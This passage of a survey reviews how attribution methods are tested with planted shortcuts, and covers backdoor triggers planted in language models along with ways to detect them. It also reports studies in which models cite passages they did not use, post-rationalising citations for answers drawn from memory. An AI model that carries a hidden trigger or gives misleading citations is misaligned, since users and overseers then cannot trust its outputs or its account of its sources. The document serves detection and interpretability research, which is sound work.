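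Bastings and colleagues used three rules. Under the single-token rule, #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. The token-in-context rule adds the condition that another special symbol must also be in the text. Under the ordered-pair rule, #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. The last two rules resemble the film ratings, since a reader can learn little about a film from a "3" unless "out of 10" follows it. For these two rules, they also put one symbol into some of the original reviews without changing the labels, so that the model would learn that one symbol alone doesn't determine the label.

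They then train a second model of the same type on the original data only. They test both models on texts that all contain the shortcut and are labeled according to the rule. The first model should score close to 100%, which shows that it follows the rule. The second should score 50%, which shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the labels. BERT scored at least 99.7% with the planted rules and an LSTM at least 99.8%, while the models trained without them scored 50%. Learning the rules lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three rules.

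This is strong evidence of what the model used for the single-token rule, but weaker evidence for the other two. Every text in the token-in-context test contains the extra symbol, so a model that ignored this symbol would also score 100%. The stray symbols in the training data encourage the model to use the extra symbol, but the accuracy test doesn't measure whether it does. A more direct test would be to delete the extra symbol and check whether the model goes back to judging the review.

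The last step is to rank the words of each test text by their scores and compare the ranking with the planted symbols. Precision at k is the share of the planted symbols among the k highest-scoring words, where k is the number of symbols in the rule:

precision at k = (planted symbols among the top k) / k

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted symbols. If a method ranks #1 first, "superb" second and #0 ninth, its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 9.

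### Good on one model, poor on another

Some results depend on how a method turns a gradient into a single score. A word's gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in its embedding. The L2 norm squares the slopes, adds them up and takes the square root, so slopes of 3 and −4 give 5. Their mean is −0.5, because opposite signs partly cancel. The table shows precision on two of the three datasets, with LIME using 3,000 altered copies of each text.

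| Model and method | Short reviews: single | Context | Pair | Long reviews: single | Context | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient L2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients from zeros | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
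| BERT, gradient L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from masks | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For BERT, gradient L2 clearly worked best, with a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. For the LSTM, its precision was only about 0.5 on six of the nine, all with two-symbol rules. Researchers had sometimes dismissed this method because its scores are never negative and so can't show that a word counted against a label. Taking the mean of the same gradients gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used the mean, had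 found single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13% of the time.

Gradient times input showed almost the opposite pattern. On the LSTM it found the single token every time in all three datasets, but on BERT its precision for short reviews was 0.29. Its perfect score on the LSTM did not extend to harder rules. For the context rule in long reviews, the mean rank a reader had to reach to find both symbols was 212, compared with 161 for random scores.

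The results of integrated gradients depended on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, its results on BERT were the same as those of gradient times input. For single tokens in short reviews, a baseline of mask symbols raised precision from 0.29 to 0.71, and one of padding symbols (which fill short texts up to a standard length) raised it to 0.79. In long reviews, however, precision was 0.28 with the padding baseline and 0.99 with the mask baseline. On short reviews, the mask baseline's precision fell from 0.71 to 0.48 when the method explained BERT's probability instead of the score used to compute it. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

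LIME was more consistent when it had enough altered copies. In BERT's third dataset, which contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, its precision for single tokens rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000. For pairs in long reviews, though, its precision was 0.71 and its mean rank was 56, so the second symbol was often far down the list. Gradient L2 had a mean rank of 2 for these pairs, the best possible.

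These figures come from one training run for each model, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that a method's reliability doesn't carry over between models, between rules, or between settings of the same method. Anyone studying a different model or kind of shortcut would have to run the protocol again.

### Simple rules and the choice of test

Natural shortcuts, such as a rating or a director's name, appear in many contexts and only make a label more likely, while the planted symbol #0 appears only where the experimenters put it. A method that finds planted symbols may therefore still miss natural shortcuts. But if it misses a symbol that decides the label by itself, there is little reason to trust it with subtler cues. Bastings and colleagues also argue for starting with words, because a reader would struggle to recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen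 coloured words.

A harder problem is that a different test may favour a different method. Serrano (2024) examined this in a University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, using three 7-billion-parameter language models without planted shortcuts. Serrano used sentences in which certain earlier words should be necessary for predicting the next one, and measured how far down a method's ranking the first of these necessary words appeared.

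One set consisted of artificial grammar sentences such as "These teenagers who aren't revealing Tina are concurring". The models gave these sentences very low probability, so Serrano had each model write a second set of more natural sentences with the same grammatical difficulty. In a third set, also written by the models, the task was to produce the name of a book's main character from the book's title. The table gives the average fraction of the ranking read for the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of the slopes' absolute values). Lower fractions are better, and the figures in brackets are for a random order.

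| Model | Artificial grammar | Natural grammar | Book characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.35 (0.53) | 0.34 (0.44) | 0.34 (0.21) |
| Mistral | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.21 (0.45) | 0.26 (0.15) |
| OLMo | 0.50 (0.54) | 0.52 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.24) |

The choice of method depended on the kind of knowledge but hardly on whether the sentences were natural, which is mildly reassuring for tests that use artificial text. On Llama and Mistral, the gradient norm beat a random order for grammar but did worse than random for books. Gradient times input came closer to random for books, at 0.24 and 0.18, so the order of the two methods changed too. The book sentences were longer, but the recommendation stayed the same when Serrano looked at the shorter half separately.

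One weakness of this comparison is that the grammar tests used contrastive scores, for one verb form against the other, while the book test used ordinary scores. Yin and Neubig had found that ordinary scores could be no better than random even for grammar, so the scoring, rather than the kind of knowledge, may explain part of the change. Mistral's book set also had only 38 sentences. Serrano's advice to test a method on the kind of information it is meant to find is still sensible, and it agrees with the results for planted rules.

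### The impossibility theorems

There is a mathematical reason why a method's good record on some models guarantees little about others. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

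An input's score can correctly describe the difference from a baseline without showing what a small change to that input would do. Suppose a model f has one input x, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Any complete method must give x the score f(1) − f(0). Take three such models, all with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The first model's output rises steadily, the second's rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then keeps falling past x = 1, and the third's reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. In all three, x gets a score of 1, but raising x slightly above 1 would increase the first output, lower the second and leave the third unchanged.

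The main theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user has to decide from one input's score which of two behaviours a model shows near the input, for instance whether its output rises or falls. Let specificity be the chance of a right answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity the chance when the second is, each taken for the least favourable model. Then for every complete and linear method

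specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the score can be guaranteed to do better.

The theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and that the baseline lies outside the region the user asks about. It also assumes that the model's output could change in almost any way between the baseline and that region, as a neural network's can, and that the user knows only the score. A word that is either present or absent doesn't meet the first condition, so the theorem doesn't directly cover questions about deleting words. Even so, the Shapley value of 0 for "good" in "not good" didn't indicate the effect of deleting the word.

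Because the least favourable model may never occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They studied simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a chosen at random, and used the sign of the score to judge whether the output was rising or falling. They proved that under certain baselines the sign is wrong for between a quarter and a half of these models. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

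The theorems leave several possibilities open. Most attribution methods are right about linear models. The gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can query the model directly by varying an input n times at random and seeing whether the output moves. If it never moves, this test never raises a false alarm, and if it does move, the chance of noticing is

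1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, with q = 2ε / (Lδ)

where ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is how far the input may vary, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With q = 0.1, 22 queries give a 90% chance. The number grows quickly when several inputs vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues give an example that needs about 20,000.

This is consistent with the good results on planted rules. Under the theorem, a score can't be relied on without further knowledge of the model, and the protocol supplies such knowledge for one model and one rule. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later proved, with a proof checked by the Lean program, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, any fixed ranking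 of those features must be wrong for one of the models. Planted symbols avoid much of this problem because nothing else in the text predicts the label.

### Shortcuts nobody has thought of

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, a developer usually doesn't know which symbols to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with image classifiers, such as one that estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. One signal they planted was a hospital tag, pasted onto the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if each of the planted signals moved fewer than 10%.

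When the tag was in the image, four heat-map methods highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the maps of normal models, which did not rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. All the methods performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, which has no obvious shape to highlight.

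Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of the two kinds of model for images without the tag and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the shortcut. Their similarity scores don't clearly support this. For three of the four methods, the score on hand X-rays was 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. Their experiment with 200 people is better evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw SmoothGrad heat maps without having heard about possible shortcuts gave the faulty model a median of 3 and the normal one a median of 4, so they were more doubtful of the faulty model but did not clearly reject it. Among participants who had heard about possible shortcuts, only those shown a method that tests for named concepts rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

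A heat map can only highlight parts of the input, so it can miss a shortcut planted in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training images and examined a test image that the model had misclassified. The patch was not in that image, so an ordinary heat map could not show it. Finding it required tracing the prediction back to the training images and highlighting parts of those. The same limit applies to text. A classifier may label a review unfavourable because it lacks a word that usually marks favourable ones, and highlighting the words present cannot show this.

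Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain information about the shortcut, even if people can't see it. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 image models with the shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a classifier to identify which group a model belonged to from its explanations, and tested it on models it had not seen. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one dataset of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second dataset, it succeeded even with images that had no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same shortcut, and someone looking for an unknown shortcut would not have such examples. The result shows that the heat maps differ, but not how to interpret them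 without those examples.

Text offers some advantage here, because people can read a shortcut word. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed "Posting" because it was out of place in a list of reasons for predicting atheism. A reader would notice #0 just as easily, but "eastwood" in a film review looks like a good reason. High precision on odd-looking symbols therefore doesn't show that people would recognise a shortcut made of ordinary words.

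### Planted triggers in large language models

Researchers have recently planted rules in large language models. The planted word is usually called a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off a backdoor. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) include one such test in *XAI-Units*, a collection modelled on software unit tests, each of which checks one small function. They fine-tuned a language model to react to the word "Bumfuzzle" and measured how much of the attribution falls on it. For tables of numbers, they set the parameters of small networks by hand, which removes the doubt about whether a trained model learned the intended rule. Their tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods, which is easy to mistake for a fault in the method itself.

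Other researchers apply attribution to the features inside a model instead of the words in its input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes language models continue in French after a trigger. It split the models' internal states into features and scored each feature's contribution to the first French tokens. In layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features were among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But a feature in a late layer can score highly because it helps produce French words, even if changing it does not control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* therefore treated attribution only as supporting evidence and also tested features by switching them off or strengthening them.

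*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution with intervention for 116 such features, without a planted rule. In its simpler setting, a feature's SHAP importance correlated only modestly (0.256) with the size of the effect of strengthening that feature. The correlation for the direction of the effect was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero.

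Planted rules can also test methods that trace a model's behaviour to examples in its training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed problematic examples, including some with a backdoor trigger, into the fine-tuning data of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A tracing method does well if it ranks those examples highest when the model shows the unwanted behaviour. The measure is again precision at k, applied to training examples instead of words.

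All these tests need an input that sets off the behaviour, which an investigator who doesn't know the trigger won't have. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes to search the model's parameters instead. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for one token, the parts of the network that first read that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token in the vocabulary, the method computes

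‖ΔW · x‖

where x is the token's internal representation, ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a table of parameters, and the bars stand for the size of the result. Ranking tokens by this number alone is unreliable, because some tokens get large values after any fine-tuning of the same base model. The method therefore compares each token's value with its values in a few models fine-tuned on clean data, and looks for tokens that stand out only in the suspect model. This requires the original model and the clean versions as well as the suspect one, and it looks for single tokens. A trigger such as the ordered pair, whose symbols mean nothing separately, could be harder to find this way.

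## Which passage an answer came from

Bastings and colleagues had to train a model on a planted rule before they could test explanations of the model. Planting a fact requires no training, only a sentence in the input. Many language models now answer questions from documents supplied with them. The answers can come from these documents or from memory, meaning what the model learned in training. If a document contains a falsehood that the model would not have produced by itself, and the model repeats it, the answer almost certainly came from the document.

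*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) used such falsehoods to test whether highlights show where an answer came from. The researchers first asked a model a question without any document and recorded its answer. For example, when they asked where Newport County A.F.C., a Welsh football club, has its headquarters, the model answered "Newport" from memory. They then put one or two passages before the question, in four scenarios.

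| Scenario | What the passages state | Answers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club has its headquarters in Ankara | Newport (memory), Ankara |
| Irrelevant | World Wrestling Entertainment has its headquarters in Santiago | Newport (memory), Santiago |
| Double conflicting | The club has its headquarters in Ankara; the club is based in Calgary | Ankara, Calgary |
| Mixed | World Wrestling Entertainment is in Santiago; the club is in Ankara | Santiago, Ankara |

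They also ran the two-passage scenarios in reverse order. The answer then shows which source the model used. In the conflicting scenario, "Ankara" means the model used the passage, and "Newport" means it used its memory.

When we know which passage an answer came from, a highlight can be clearly wrong. In another of their examples, the first passage gives the answer "Philadelphia", the second gives "Cleveland", and the model answers "Cleveland". A highlight on "Philadelphia" directs the reader to the first passage, which did not supply the answer. The highlight still looks plausible because Philadelphia is also a possible answer to the question.

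The answer "Ankara" is better evidence of where a model got its answer than "Newport" is. Hardly any model would place a Welsh club in Turkey unprompted, but a model that answers "Newport" may have read the word in the question or in the false passage, which in the published example describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales". Sun and colleagues removed passages that contained the answer a model gives from memory, but they seem to have missed this one.

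### MechLight and three older methods

Sun and colleagues tested highlights for five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two of Qwen2.5. Three of the four attribution methods were familiar. Ablation replaced one token at a time with a padding symbol. Integrated gradients started from a text made of padding symbols and used ten steps, fewer than its inventors recommend. The attention method found the head in the last layer that contributed most to the answer and displayed that head's weights.

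The fourth method, MechLight, is their own. It borrows from mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the individual parts of a network do. MechLight looks at the attention heads in every layer and calculates how much each one directly adds to the model's score for the two competing answers:

S = contribution to "Ankara" − contribution to "Newport"

MechLight picks the head with the largest S if the model answered "Ankara", and the head with the smallest S if it answered "Newport". It then shows that head's attention weights as the highlight. Suppose the model answered "Ankara", and head A adds 2.0 to the score for "Ankara" and 1.8 to the score for "Newport", while head B adds 1.2 and −0.3. MechLight picks head B, whose S is 1.5, because head A contributes more to "Ankara" but hardly affects the choice between the two answers.

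This is the contrastive idea that Yin and Neubig applied to grammar, and only MechLight used it. The other three methods explained only the score of the given answer, so part of any advantage for MechLight may come from the contrast rather than the choice of heads. MechLight also requires both candidate answers to be known. The experimenters know them because they planted them, but an ordinary user may not. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that later layers can cancel what a head adds, and that attention weights do not necessarily reflect influence, as the dispute of 2019 showed.

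They used three kinds of measure. Rank margins compare how high a passage's words rank when the answer came from that passage and when it came from elsewhere. A positive margin means that the words rank higher when the model used them. Simulatability is how well the five highest scores predict the source of the answer. One way to express it is

share of uncertainty removed = I(Y; X) / H(Y)

where Y is the source, X stands for the five scores, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the source beforehand, and I(Y; X) is the amount by which the scores reduce it. The third measure, mean reciprocal rank, concerns the answer word itself. A method gets 1 if "Ankara" has the highest score in the text, ½ if it comes second, and 0.1 if it comes tenth, and these values are averaged over all cases.

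### How well the highlights revealed the source

With one conflicting passage, ablation typically removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty about the answer's source, MechLight about 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention about 9%. If the two sources are equally common, the uncertainty starts at one bit, and ablation reduces it to about 0.8 bits. With an irrelevant passage, all four methods did better, and MechLight outperformed ablation.

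The percentages may still flatter the methods. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, Sun and colleagues took each case, found the five cases with the most similar scores, and looked at the mix of sources among them. Five cases can't split evenly, and by chance they are often lopsided, so some uncertainty seems to disappear even when the scores mean nothing. With two equally common sources, random scores would appear to remove

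1 − (10/32 · 0.722 + 20/32 · 0.971) ≈ 0.17

where 0.722 and 0.971 are the uncertainties, in bits, of a four-to-one and a three-to-two split. MechLight's 16.5% is no better than that. The 9% for integrated gradients and attention is lower still, which suggests that the actual calculation differed somehow from the published description. A second measure, which tests a small classifier on each case before training on it, does not have this flaw and showed similar trends. The order of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

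When there were two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, and ablation removed 17.9%. But no method reliably ranked the right passage higher within a single text. In the longer texts, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, which is closer to the question, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one. If the answer came from the second passage, as "Cleveland" did, MechLight was therefore likely to make the "Philadelphia" mistake of ranking the first passage higher. The biases remained after the passages swapped places, so the content of the passages doesn't explain them.

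Sun and colleagues leave open whether the biases come from the methods or from the models, which are known to use some parts of a long text more than others. Since all four methods explained the same models, the models' heavier use of one position could hardly account for both biases, so at least some of the methods must be adding their own. A user with two retrieved passages could check for this by swapping them. If the answer stays the same but the highlight moves to the other passage, position probably determines which passage is highlighted.

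Accuracy also fell as the texts grew longer. With two passages from Fakepedia, one of the four datasets, ablation usually failed to put the answer word among the ten highest-scoring tokens. MechLight also did worse on ConflictQA, another dataset with longer passages. The average passage length is 38 in the dataset with the shortest texts and 705 in Fakepedia. No unit is given, but the printed examples suggest characters, which would make the average Fakepedia passage little more than a hundred words long. Systems that answer questions from documents often give the model far more text.

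The methods found the answer word more easily than they identified the source of the answer. With one conflicting passage, the median reciprocal rank was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for ablation, while attention averaged 0.147. With two conflicting passages, MechLight averaged 0.526 and integrated gradients 0.436. Integrated gradients came second here, although it was nearly useless for telling whether the model had used the passage. That result is not very impressive, because a program that searched the passage for the word in the answer would score 1 without using the model.

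### The same methods in removal tests

Sun and colleagues also ran the standard removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is higher when removing the highlighted text hurts the answer, and sufficiency is higher when the highlighted text alone preserves it. They draw two conclusions from the scores that are hard to reconcile. They find it surprising that integrated gradients and attention did poorly, because both score high on faithfulness. Later they argue that the better results for ablation and MechLight confirm a potential link between faithfulness and usefulness.

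The scores are in an appendix and cover two models, two datasets, and either one or two conflicting passages, which makes eight comparisons on each measure. The following counts show how often each method came first.

| Method | First on comprehensiveness | First on sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 |
| Attention | 3 | 0 |
| MechLight | 0 | 4 |

The comprehensiveness scores show no sign of the link. The two methods that were worst at revealing the source came first in five of eight comparisons, and MechLight never placed higher than third. The sufficiency scores fit better, but MechLight also came last in two of the eight comparisons and won another by 2,283.02 to 2,283.39. The size of these numbers is a reason for caution. By the stated formula, they are average falls in the log-probability of a short answer, but a fall of 2,283 would mean that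 the probability shrank by a factor of e^2,283, so something else must have entered the calculation.

Only the claim about ablation holds up on both measures. A developer choosing a method by comprehensiveness would have picked attention about as often as ablation, even though attention barely distinguished answers that came from memory from those that came from the passage.

### What the source leaves open

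The source of an answer reveals only some of the words the model used. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the word "Ankara" in the passage. But it also had to work out that this passage answered the question, and for that it probably used "Newport County" and "headquarters". An explanation that highlights those words might be perfectly faithful and still do badly on reciprocal rank, which scores only the answer word.

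Sun and colleagues looked at 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model copied the answer from the passage but the answer word was not among the five highest-scoring tokens. The highlights fell on neighbouring names and descriptions in about half of the failures on ConflictQA and a third of those on Fakepedia. They fell on the question in about half of the failures on ConflictQA and on the dataset of capital cities. Neither is clearly a mistake, since a model has to use the question to know that someone is asking for a capital. In about a third of the failures on the shorter texts, the highlights fell on full stops and words like "The". These look more like mistakes, but they may still be correct. Testing this would require changing those words too and seeing whether the answer changes.

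A more basic limit is that the method can identify the source only when the passage and the model's memory give different answers. In ordinary use they usually give the same one, so the answer "Newport" could have come from either. Sun and colleagues say that no gold standard exists for such cases.

### Support and contribution

Systems that answer from documents usually show their users citations rather than heat maps. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model answers from them, usually putting a number after each statement to cite a passage. A reader may conclude both that the passage supports the statement and that the model got the statement from it.

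Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these two relations in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output, because the source contains the same words, the output paraphrases it, or the output follows from it. The same sources would corroborate the same sentence if another model wrote it. A contributive attribution identifies a source that helped to produce the output, so it holds only for a particular model.

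Worledge and colleagues said that a training document contributes to a model's answer if the model, trained without that document, would have given an answer with a different meaning. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if the model would have said "At least 3,000 kilometers" without it, but not if the model would have said "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing. Later authors have used the same two terms for passages supplied with a question.

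Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage was among those supplied to the model, supports the claim, and causally influenced it. A model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might write "Berlin" from memory and then look for a passage that agrees. The citation would be correct because the passage supports the claim, but unfaithful because the passage did not influence it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

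Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) evaluate what they call citation faithfulness in medical answers by checking whether each cited abstract supports the sentence, which is corroboration. In law, either corroboration or dependence can be present without the other. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) points out that a model can invent a citation while its verdict follows the real authority, or cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on.

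### Moving a citation by planting a few words

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included it among the sources, and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as passages 1 and 2.

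They did this with three kinds of passage and counted only the cases where the new answer still contained the original statement (63 to 70% of them).

| Passage that received the words | Cases counted | Passage cited for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

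The planted passages might have contained enough information to justify the citation. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited a planted passage and gave it only that passage. It produced the original statement in 14 to 21% of these cases, compared with at least 30% when it had one or all of the passages it had originally cited. Most planted passages therefore did not supply the answer. The model produced the statement most often when the planted passage was relevant, as expected, since a passage about *Rocky* that ends in "Carl Weathers" comes closer to answering the question than a speech by Nixon does.

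In this experiment, one model cited a passage 57% of the time after the experimenters had added to it the words the model was about to write. This is the experiment's best-known result, but the abstract reports it as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a finding about current systems. The experiment did not measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. In the Apollo Creed case, the citations of passages 1 and 2 may well have been faithful both times.

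Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a comparison it had lacked. They measured

effect = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | no words planted)

because a model might have cited the passage anyway. Their models had 7 billion parameters and had to give exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The experimenters added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the citation moved there, although the article was still among the sources.

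The comparison makes no difference for supplied passages that the model had not cited, because removing the planted words restores the original input, where the probability of citing the passage is zero. It does matter for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer. If any citation of such a passage counts, the model cites it 79 to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, because the experimenters had chosen passages that the model cited. A positive effect, of 11 to 20 percentage points, appeared only when they counted just the citations attached to the relevant sentence.

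With uncited passages, the effect on the base model was 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about web texts. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one cited sentence in seven, but the three sets together come to 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Three models trained further to search for and give correct answers moved their citations about as often as the base model did, and one of them did so more often on the web texts, at 5.9%. This is not surprising, since the training rewarded correct answers regardless of the citations.

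It is less clear what a moved citation means. Khan and Bhuyan mention another reading, that a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions when it cites the one containing the planted words, since the words really are there. The test also shows only that a few matching words can determine the citation, not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Heath Ledger's name in the article and then picked a citation by a separate and cruder process.

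van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of such a process inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They asked for the capital of Uganda twice, once with a document stating that it is Kampala and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this affected D, the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop:

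score = (D after copying − D with irrelevant document) / (D with relevant document − D with irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the citation. The decision whether to cite depended on many parts of the network, and early on it depended on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The word "Uganda" in the question was the same in both runs, yet copying the internal values at that word could restore or break the citation. The values at the answer word were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had used it to answer.

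The parts of the model that van Dort and Heuss identified control citing. Amplifying them by 20% brought back over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a set of them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not check whether answering and citing use the same parts. They studied one model, mostly with one short document at a time.

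### Editing the fact itself

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answers came from the passages it was given or from memory. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They labelled the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. For example, after they changed the year in passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, a Qwen model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages.

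| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to tell the two apart.

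The first version of this experiment gave much higher rates, such as 18.7% instead of 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Abbas and colleagues had edited the passages but not their titles. If a passage still had the title "2016 Summer Olympics", a model could read the true year there, and the test would wrongly attribute the answer to memory. In 31 to 95% of the cases labelled as memory, depending on the model and dataset, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. Like the word "Newport" in the passage about the football club, this makes a model appear to ignore its sources more than it does.

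The usual automatic check, in which a separate model judges whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at finding the claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect the check to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't fit their experiment, where the edits had removed the true number from every passage. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, none of the 35 claims from memory had its number in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checking model failed because it didn't notice a wrong year, which is worrying because it means the model was also bad at judging whether a passage supports a claim.

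They also tested whether attribution methods could tell the two kinds of claim apart. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5. The best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. Removing one passage at a time averaged only 0.61. When several passages contain the same number, or the model already knows it, removing one passage changes little.

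Even an AUROC of 0.79 was too low for practical use, because claims from memory were so rare that most of the claims a method flagged came from the passages. The comparison also doesn't fully separate what the model knows from where its claim came from. Without the passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could supply the original number for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of these. A method that detects what the model knows would flag all 220, including those 191. Among the 220 claims, AUROC fell to 0.651.

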